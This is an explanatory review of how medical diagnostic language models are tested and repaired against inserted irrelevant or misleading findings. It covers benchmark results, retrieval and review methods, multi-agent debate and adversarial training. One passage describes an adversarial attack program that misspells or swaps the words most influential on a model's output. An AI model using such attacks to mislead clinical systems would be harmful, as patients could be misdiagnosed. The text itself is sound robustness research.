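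The choice of records also affects the results. In the control cases, the reference differential rates the correct disease and its rival almost equally, so naming the rival is not a serious error. This may help explain why no model got much more than half of these cases right. The trap cases should be easier because the replaced detail breaks the tie, which makes it more surprising that models switched so rarely.

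The models may have come closer than their scores show. At least two of the three judges had to accept each trap case, so GPT-5, Gemini or both had agreed, when shown the new diagnosis, that the text pointed to it. A model that recognizes a diagnosis when shown it might well rank it second on a list. Because *MedEinst* scores only one answer, it would count a model as trapped even if the model had raised embolism from sixth place to second.

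GPT-5's written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In about 35% of the errors examined, the reasoning left out the replaced detail. In 43% it included the detail but did not follow it up, and in 22% it interpreted the detail to fit the old diagnosis. (*MedEinst* describes the last two figures as shares of the errors that mention the detail, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the errors examined.) GPT-5 itself classified the errors, and experts checked some of the classifications. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with consistently high trap rates.

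### MamaBench: the same logic in maternal and child health

For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases by hand, each case told in the words of a patient or parent. To make the second case in a pair, they changed as few details as they could while still changing the diagnosis. They might replace a symptom, make it more severe, alter a risk factor or the timing, or add a second condition. Each model gave one diagnosis per case, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether it was correct.

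| Model | Reference material | Base case correct | Both correct | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | None | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | Plain retrieval | 77.4% | 46.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | Evidence-aware retrieval | 77.0% | 49.3% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Evidence-aware retrieval | 81.6% | 65.0% | 20.3% |

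GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the base cases, but the share of pairs in which the model got both cases right was 11 percentage points higher for GPT-5.4. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that difference.

These Bias Trap Rates are not comparable with those from *MedEinst* because *MamaBench* counts any wrong answer on the changed case, while *MedEinst* counts only repetitions of the old diagnosis. GPT-5's rate on *MedEinst* would be about 71% instead of 52% if any wrong answer counted.

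The broader count also casts doubt on whether the *MamaBench* rate measures what Adewuyi and colleagues call diagnostic fixation. They published the number of pairs with each outcome for one GPT-4o setup, which used plain retrieval of five passages. When GPT-4o got the base case right, it got the changed case wrong in 61 of 155 pairs (39%). When it got the base case wrong, it got the changed case wrong in 26 of 62 (42%). If the model were fixating on its first diagnosis, the first figure should be clearly higher. With evidence-aware retrieval, both figures are 36%. So for GPT-4o, the Bias Trap Rate is close to the ordinary error rate on the changed cases. Much of the fall from 77.4% to 46.5% would happen with any two cases of similar difficulty, because getting two answers right is harder than getting one. Recording whether each wrong answer was the base case's diagnosis would fix the measure.

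#### What retrieval added

Plain retrieval looks for reference passages that resemble the whole case. The two cases in a pair differ in a detail that changes the diagnosis, but their similarity was still about 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the search returns nearly the same passages for both.

Adewuyi and colleagues' evidence-aware method tries to bring that detail into the search:

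1. A small model lists the findings in the case, such as the patient's age, the severity of the symptoms and any risk factors.
2. A program retrieves five passages in the usual way and compares each finding with them. A finding whose best match scores below 0.6 counts as a gap.
3. For each gap, the program runs another search on how that finding changes the management of the condition. The model receives up to eight passages in total.
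4. Written instructions tell the model to reach a diagnosis from the case first, to consider every finding, and to overrule the passages if they conflict with its clinical reasoning.

In separate tests of the method's parts on GPT-4o, finding the gaps without filling them left the number of pairs the model got right unchanged at 94. Adding the written instructions alone raised the number to 101, and the complete method raised it to 107. So about half of the improvement came from the instructions rather than better passages. The instructions were based on an analysis of 113 earlier failures. If those failures came from *MamaBench* itself, which seems likely, the gain may be smaller on new cases.

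The claim that plain retrieval gives no benefit is weaker because it rests on comparing two different models. GPT-4o with retrieval had almost the same Bias Trap Rate as Kimi K2.5 without it, but there is no run of GPT-4o without retrieval. Retrieving more passages at least didn't help, as GPT-4o got 101 pairs right with two passages and 94 with five.

With the complete method, Claude got both answers right in 141 pairs, up from 132. By McNemar's test, this net gain of nine is significant only if no more than 21 pairs changed, counting both gains and losses, and the published totals don't include that count.

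### Responding in proportion

A good model should change its list of diagnoses more for a strong finding than for a weak one. Feng and colleagues tested this in the 318 cases into which they inserted misleading evidence. For each decoy diagnosis, they wrote a weak and a strong version of the evidence, matched in type, direction and format, so that comparing the model's responses to the two versions would isolate the effect of strength.

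The nine models reacted more to the strong version, which is reasonable while the diagnosis is still open. But the added confidence in the decoy persisted after all the original evidence had arrived, and final accuracy was up to 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. Strong evidence also moved the models towards the decoy when it came after the case had been settled. The models can evidently tell strong evidence from weak, but they are bad at discounting strong evidence once other findings have ruled out the decoy.

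Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's single answer may understate how good its ranking of diseases is. Changing the order of the findings often changed the submitted diagnosis. But in runs that reached the decisive finding in both orders, the models gave the ten candidate diseases almost the same probabilities at that point, with an average difference of 0.009 to 0.044, where zero means identical. The order affected when and whether the models answered more than it affected their ranking. Models also gave the correct disease an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86 when the evidence became sufficient, although some then waited or never answered. A tester who records the ranking at a fixed point avoids confusing a change in ranking with a change in when or whether the model answers.

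### Telling a justified change from a shortcut

A model's list of diagnoses can change in the right direction for a bad reason. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) looked for such cases in five small open models. For each of 500 DDXPlus patients, they selected eight findings and showed the models all 256 possible combinations of them. For each combination, they calculated a margin by subtracting the score of the closest rival diagnosis from the score of the diagnosis under study.

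Comparing the margins shows whether findings have an effect together that they lack separately. For two findings, A and B:

interaction = margin with both − margin with A only − margin with B only + margin with neither

Suppose the margin for asthma is −2 with neither wheezing nor a night-time cough, 0 with wheezing alone, −1 with the cough alone and 3 with both. Wheezing adds 2 and the cough adds 1, so without an interaction the two together would raise the margin to 1. The margin is actually 3, so the interaction is 2.

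A large interaction can be justified. Findings that suggest pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma, and such conflicts made up 47% of all interaction strength on DDXPlus. Because whether an effect is justified depends on the diagnosis, Liao and colleagues gave each finding a role relative to the disease under study: it can support the disease, count against it, support a rival, describe the patient's background or have no clear bearing. A program flagged interactions in which an absent or unrelated finding raised the margin.

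Five medical reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions without knowing which model they came from or how the program had labelled them. They found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 that the program had flagged for misusing negated or absent findings. In some, the absence of recent travel increased support for asthma or allergic sinusitis. In others, an entry about the skin, such as the absence of peeling, increased support for a groin hernia or influenza. Liao and colleagues picked strong and suspicious interactions, so 111 out of 130 is not an estimate of how often models use evidence properly.

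Two further checks narrow the list of suspects. One repeats the scoring with different wording, with the diseases in a different order, and with hidden findings marked "not specified" instead of left out. This cut a set of 300 flagged interactions to 120 and raised the share that reviewers confirmed as failures from 55% to 80%. The other removes the suspicious finding from the full case and looks at the result:

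| Diagnosis | What was removed | Change in margin | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myasthenia gravis (a muscle disease) | Family history naming the disease | −9.50 in one model, −6.13 in another | The name inflates confidence; in the second model, the disease lost first place |
| Groin hernia | Skin findings | +2.25 | Odd local effect, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it |
| Lupus | Skin findings | −7.50 | Justified, because lupus affects the skin |

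The margins are differences between logarithms, so a fall of 6.13 divides the disease's advantage over its closest alternative by about 460. A family history of myasthenia gravis is evidence, but hardly that strong. The hernia and lupus rows show why a tester can't list skin findings as irrelevant and count every model response to them as an error.

In these cases, the effects of removing single findings revealed none of the 11 invalid interactions, and the effects of removing pairs revealed four. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the reviewers' sample came from an analysis of groups of up to three findings. Even so, a model may pass a test with one inserted symptom and still misuse that symptom in combination with others.

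Given the cluster around absent findings, testers could easily add to the stability half of the paired check a statement that the patient does *not* have some irrelevant symptom. For the woman with embolism, "She has no rash" would work, but "She has not travelled recently" would be relevant to the diagnosis because long flights raise the risk of clots.

### Reading the two results together

*MedEinst* and *MamaBench* contain no irrelevant insertions, so they measure how responsive a model is but not how stable. Disruption alone measures stability but not responsiveness, so the model in the top right cell of this table would score best on it. Before placing a model in the table, the tester should compare its stability with that of two runs on clean text and set the pass marks for both tests.

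| | Responsive | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The list follows the evidence. The model is ready for a supervised trial on real notes, for the diseases that the test covered. | The list mostly reflects which diseases the model favours by default. It may look reliable on typical patients but will miss the unusual ones, so doctors should not use it to widen a differential. |
| **Unstable** | The model picks up decisive findings but also stray ones. It may help with short notes that a doctor has checked, and is the best candidate for repair. | Changes in the list don't track the evidence. The tester should first rule out technical causes, such as an encoder cutting off the decisive finding; if there are none, the model is unfit for use. |

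## Reducing the disruption

A model that responds to stray findings as well as decisive ones is worth fixing, and some fixes take little effort. A developer can start by adding a warning to the prompt, then add checks of the evidence, and retrain the model only if those fail.

### A warning in the prompt

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a warning prompt designed to reduce false statements. They wrote 300 simulated patient descriptions and put one made-up item in each, which could be a disease, a lab test, or a sign seen on examination or on a scan. They gave the descriptions to six chat models with the usual settings, with the warning, and at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. A model failed a case if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

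The prompt lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, went from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. This makes sense because a model at that setting always picks the most probable next word, so if the most probable response accepts the fabricated detail, the model will make the same mistake every time.

These rates don't measure how much fabricated details disrupt a diagnosis. A model could discuss a fabricated blood test at length and still rank the correct disease first. It could also rank that disease lower because of the test without mentioning the test, just as GPT-5.4 often failed to mention the inserted sentence that had changed its answer.

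A warning may also help less with irrelevant symptoms than with fabricated details. In the MedDistractQA study, telling models to ignore irrelevant information did not significantly improve their accuracy. This may be because a model can recognize a fabricated test as unfamiliar, whereas an itchy scalp is a common complaint, so the model has to determine that it is unrelated to sudden breathlessness.

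The warning adds only a few words to each request, but it could make a model less responsive to real findings. Tender ribs are a true finding and deserve some weight. A model prompted to give odd details less weight might also underweight absent breath sounds, which should move pneumothorax to the top of the list. The developer should run the paired check with and without the warning.

### Reasoning in steps within one answer

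Another option is to prompt the model to work through the diagnosis in a fixed order. In *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, Koo (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini predict the diagnoses at each patient's next visit from the discharge summaries of 8,000 MIMIC patients. The models first named plausible broad groups of disease and then specific diagnoses within those groups. In principle, this could limit the effect of a stray symptom, because an itchy scalp would have to make skin disease a plausible group before the model could list scalp dermatitis.

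Koo corrupted the notes in four ways: removing laboratory values, duplicating an earlier note, replacing words with others that sound alike, and adding character errors like those scanners make. Recall at 10, the share of the next visit's diagnoses found among ten predictions, stayed between 47.8% and 48.1% for Gemini and between 36.1% and 36.4% for GPT-4o mini, so there was almost no disruption to reduce. None of the corruptions added a new symptom, although the duplicated note resembles text copied forward from earlier notes, which can add one.

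The stepwise prompt contributed little to performance. Without it, GPT-4o mini's recall fell by about half a point, on both the original notes and those with scanning errors. Merging the disease categories had a much larger effect. Recall was 36.3% with 46 broad categories and 10.9% without the merging. But merging also makes the task easier, since ten random picks cover 22% of 46 categories but only 3% of the 295 that Koo started with. Broad categories can also hide disruption, because the score doesn't change when one disease is swapped for another in the same category.

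These results give no reason to expect stepwise reasoning to protect a ranked list of diagnoses from inserted symptoms, though its only drawback is a longer answer. Raising a model's reasoning effort is not a reliable alternative, since it reduced the harm from misleading clinician input in only some models.

### A separate check before the diagnosis

EVD-HARNESS, the method that Feng and colleagues developed, separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. They tested it on MedEVM, their benchmark of cases that unfold one observation at a time, each with ten candidate diagnoses. The method works as follows:

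1. Before any testing, a language model reads published case reports and extracts which diseases resemble each other, what they have in common, and which findings tell them apart. The results become a set of linked reference pages.
2. When an observation arrives, a program adds it to the patient's record and retrieves pages relevant to the record and the ten candidates.
3. The diagnosing model reads the record and the pages, then proposes a diagnosis or waits.
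4. If it proposes one, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate context. It has to quote the findings that favour this disease over its rivals and name any missing information that could change the choice.
5. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the record. The system submits the diagnosis only if the review accepts it, finds no important gap and has valid quotations. Otherwise, it waits.

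In the invented case of the woman with pulmonary embolism, the review should reject chest-wall pain as the diagnosis because it doesn't explain the swollen calf. The quotation check wouldn't help, because it confirms that a finding is in the text, and the inserted sentence is in the text too.

The table compares five models with and without the method. An answer flip means an addition changed the submitted diagnosis or whether the model submitted one. A decoy error means the model submitted the decoy diagnosis after strong misleading evidence but before the correcting evidence arrived.

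| Model | Flips after irrelevant text, alone | With EVD-HARNESS | Decoy errors, alone | With EVD-HARNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.5% | 1.8% | 54.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.0% | 1.1% | 66.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 3.8% | 33.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 27.4% | 6.9% |

When the models worked alone, repeated and paraphrased findings caused slightly more flips on average than irrelevant text did. Claude's rates were 30.8% and 31.5% when it worked alone, and both were 3.4% with EVD-HARNESS. The models therefore seem to react to any extra text. The irrelevant text, such as a remark about sunny weather, was also very easy to dismiss, which makes it more like the parking-ticket control than the symptom of an itchy scalp.

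Part of the improvement probably comes from the models answering more cases. On their own, Claude left 60% of cases unanswered and DeepSeek 39%, and these two models also had the most flips. With EVD-HARNESS, they left only 8% and 1% unanswered, so there were far fewer cases where an added sentence could switch a model between answering and not answering.

The decoy errors come from the 318 cases with misleading evidence. In one, a 56-year-old man has been losing his hearing for a year because of a fungus ball in his middle ear. The inserted finding is a pressure test that suggests fluid behind the eardrum, and a later tissue sample shows the fungus. A model that answers before it receives the tissue result is likely to choose the decoy. EVD-HARNESS reduces this error largely because it is designed to make early answers harder.

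Waiting alone improved accuracy on this benchmark. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues only blocked answers until the evidence was sufficient, and accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points in the cases where a model had originally answered too early. A model that reads a finished note can't gain from waiting because it already has all the evidence.

#### The method or the extra computation

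EVD-HARNESS also raised accuracy on MedEVM's original cases, by 12 to 51 percentage points. Claude gained the most, rising from 34.2% to 85.3%, but most of its gain came from shortening the visible history of past actions and changing the output format, which have little to do with weighing evidence. On a subset of 200 cases, Claude scored 37.5% under the original procedure, 75.0% with those two changes alone, and 86.5% with the full method, which adds reference pages and a review. In the other four models, the two changes alone lowered accuracy slightly, and the pages and review together then added 16.5 to 25.5 points.

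The reference pages helped more than the review. Removing the pages lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. Randomly chosen pages raised accuracy by only one point, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Pages organized around the differences between candidate diseases helped more than ordinary pages on the same diseases. The evidence-aware retrieval in *MamaBench* also searches for details that separate one diagnosis from another.

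A test on ordinary multiple-choice questions is more relevant to inserted symptoms, because the model receives the whole case at once. Feng and colleagues also included a control for computation, in which a model answered each question six times and its most frequent answer was counted as its final answer. The table gives the accuracy.

| Model | One answer | Most frequent of six | Full EVD-HARNESS | EVD-HARNESS without review |
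|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 58.0% | 57.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0% | 53.6% | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.2% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.7% | 64.9% | 67.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.8% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 77.6% |

The full method beat six-answer voting in three of the five models and lost to it in two. Without the review, it beat voting in all five, though only by 0.1 points in Qwen3-32B. The reference pages therefore help more than repeated answers do. The review lowered accuracy on complete cases by 2 to 8 points, probably because rejecting a diagnosis left the question unanswered, which counted as wrong.

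A developer who wants a ranked list should thus start with the reference pages. An added review could move a poorly supported disease down the list instead of blocking the answer. Each review requires at least one more model call, and someone has to build and maintain the pages. The flip tests used only the one-observation-at-a-time format, so the stability gain on finished notes is unknown. The effect on responsiveness is also unknown, because none of these tests replaced a decisive finding to see whether the diagnosis changed, although the higher accuracy shows that EVD-HARNESS doesn't simply repeat a fixed answer.

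### Agents that criticise one another

A developer can divide the work among several models instead of having one model review itself. *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten copies of a small chat model, called agents, with different instructions. Three reason about the case, three search medical sources, two check for safety and consistency, and two combine the arguments into a decision. The agents exchange criticisms over several rounds and stop when none of them raises a substantial new argument.

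The published example shows how discussion among a group of agents could reduce the disruption from an inserted detail. A patient has clear signs of a heart attack, and the text adds that he recently ate sushi. A single model gave food poisoning as the diagnosis. In the group, one agent's response was that the sushi didn't explain the radiating chest pain or the ECG, and the group's diagnosis remained a heart attack.

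Meng and colleagues report that distractors lowered the group's accuracy only slightly, while single large models lost more. They show this in a graph without exact figures, and they describe the test inconsistently. They mention spurious symptoms in the main text, but when defining the robustness score they refer to MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test whose distractors are difficult wrong answer options. The main evidence that the group resists inserted symptoms is therefore the sushi example. All the scores are for single multiple-choice answers, not ranked lists.

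The gains are clearer on unaltered questions. The table shows accuracy for groups of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a single 70-billion-parameter Llama for comparison. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.

| System | MedQA | Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
|---|---|---|
| Single large model | 59.8% | 42.4% |
| Ten agents, simple vote | 74.8% | 52.1% |
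| Ten agents, no search of medical sources | 78.9% | 54.0% |
| Ten agents, full method | 84.6% | 64.9% |

The agents scored about 10 points higher on MedQA and 13 points higher on the difficult cases when they debated than when they voted. This suggests that the group's advantage doesn't come only from having several opinions. But debating also takes more computation than voting, which may explain part of the difference. Searching medical sources accounts for about half of the group's lead over the large model on the difficult cases. The score on those cases rose from 60.2% with six agents to 64.9% with ten and 67.5% with fifteen, so each added agent helped less.

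The group needs 35% to 40% less memory than a single large model, but it uses about a fifth to a quarter more computation and takes roughly twice as long, at about a minute per question. Meng and colleagues advise against using it for urgent tasks such as emergency triage. A fairer test would give the voting agents and the debating agents the same amount of computation and the same inserted symptoms. It should also include patients who do have food poisoning after eating sushi, because a group that dismisses every meal as irrelevant would misdiagnose them.

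### Training on altered text

Training changes the model itself, so it requires more preparation but adds no computation to each diagnosis. It suits encoder models, which can't follow a warning or take part in a debate. These models also take little computation to train because they are small. BioBERT has about 110 million parameters, while Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion.

The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered texts that make the model fail and add them to the training data with the correct answers. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) applied it to four encoders, including BioBERT and Bio-ClinicalBERT. One of the attack programs used, TextBugger, removes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's output. It then misspells those words or replaces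 them with others of similar meaning.

Character changes lowered the encoders' performance by an average of 21 percentage points, and word changes by 18.9. Training the encoders on a mixture of clean and altered texts raised performance on altered texts by 11.3 points, roughly half of the loss. It also raised performance on clean text by 2.4 points, probably because the altered texts served as additional training examples.

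None of the five tasks involved suggesting diagnoses, and none of the attacks inserted a symptom. The later training experiments by Sadi and colleagues and by Sijan and colleagues also varied the wording and noise of the text without changing its clinical content.

There are good reasons to doubt that protection against one kind of alteration carries over to another. Training rewards any pattern that gives the right answer on the training texts, including patterns that have nothing to do with medicine. Suppose a developer inserts one irrelevant skin complaint at the end of every report. The encoder could learn any of these rules:

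| What the encoder might learn | Where it would fail |
|---|---|
| Ignore the last sentence | The same complaint appears at the start, or the last sentence contains the swollen calf |
| Ignore skin complaints | The irrelevant symptom is a bad knee, or the patient has lupus |
| Ignore sentences in a different style | The inserted sentence matches the rest of the note |
| Ignore anything added to a typical case | The addition is decisive |

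The last rule is the most dangerous. If every altered report in training keeps its original diagnosis, training always rewards ignoring additions. Even a misleading symptom, if it is a true finding such as rib tenderness, should change the probabilities somewhat, so training the encoder to keep exactly the same scores would teach it an error.

The remedy is to vary the position, style and subject of the insertions, and to include reports in which a changed finding changes the diagnosis. Developers can do this with DDXPlus, using its symptom frequencies to recalculate the reference differential for each altered report. *MedEinst*'s pairs provide examples of diagnosis-changing reports, but any pairs used for training are no longer suitable for testing.

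### Testing the repaired model

A repair can look successful simply because the test repeats the sentences for which the developer designed it. The retest therefore needs new material, which the tester should set aside before the repair begins:

1. Reserve patients, symptoms and decoy diagnoses that the developer will not see. New sentences about the same itchy scalp are not enough, because the model may have learned to ignore that symptom.
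2. Let the developer choose the prompt, settings or training data using the remaining material, then allow no further changes. If the developer adjusts the repair after seeing the results, the tester needs another reserved set.
3. Run the original and repaired models on the same clean texts, irrelevant insertions, misleading insertions and controls. Keep the list length, the disease-matching rules and the cutoffs from the first test, and run the clean texts twice.
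4. If the first test searched for the most damaging sentences, repeat the search against the repaired model. Sentences chosen because they fooled the original model will flatter any replacement, even one that is equally fragile in other places.
5. Run the responsiveness check on reserved pairs of cases.
6. Give the original model the same computing budget as the repaired one. For a ranked list, it can produce several lists per case, which the tester combines by averaging each disease's rank, with the same rule for missing diseases as before.
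7. Compare the models case by case, using a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the change in disruption at each cutoff.

The tester should decide in advance how much clean accuracy and responsiveness the repair may cost. The following results are invented and use cutoff 3:

| Measure | Original model | Original, three lists combined | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hit rate | 80% | 82% | 81% |
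| Disruption, insertions used during the repair | 12 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| Disruption, new insertions | 12 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| Responsiveness | 85% | 86% | 70% |
| Model calls per case | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The repair removes three quarters of the disruption from familiar insertions but only a quarter from new ones. Combining three lists from the original model achieves most of that smaller reduction. The repaired model also misses 30% of real changes in the diagnosis, compared with 15% for the original. A developer with these results should keep the original model, combine its lists if the extra calls are practical, and try a different repair.
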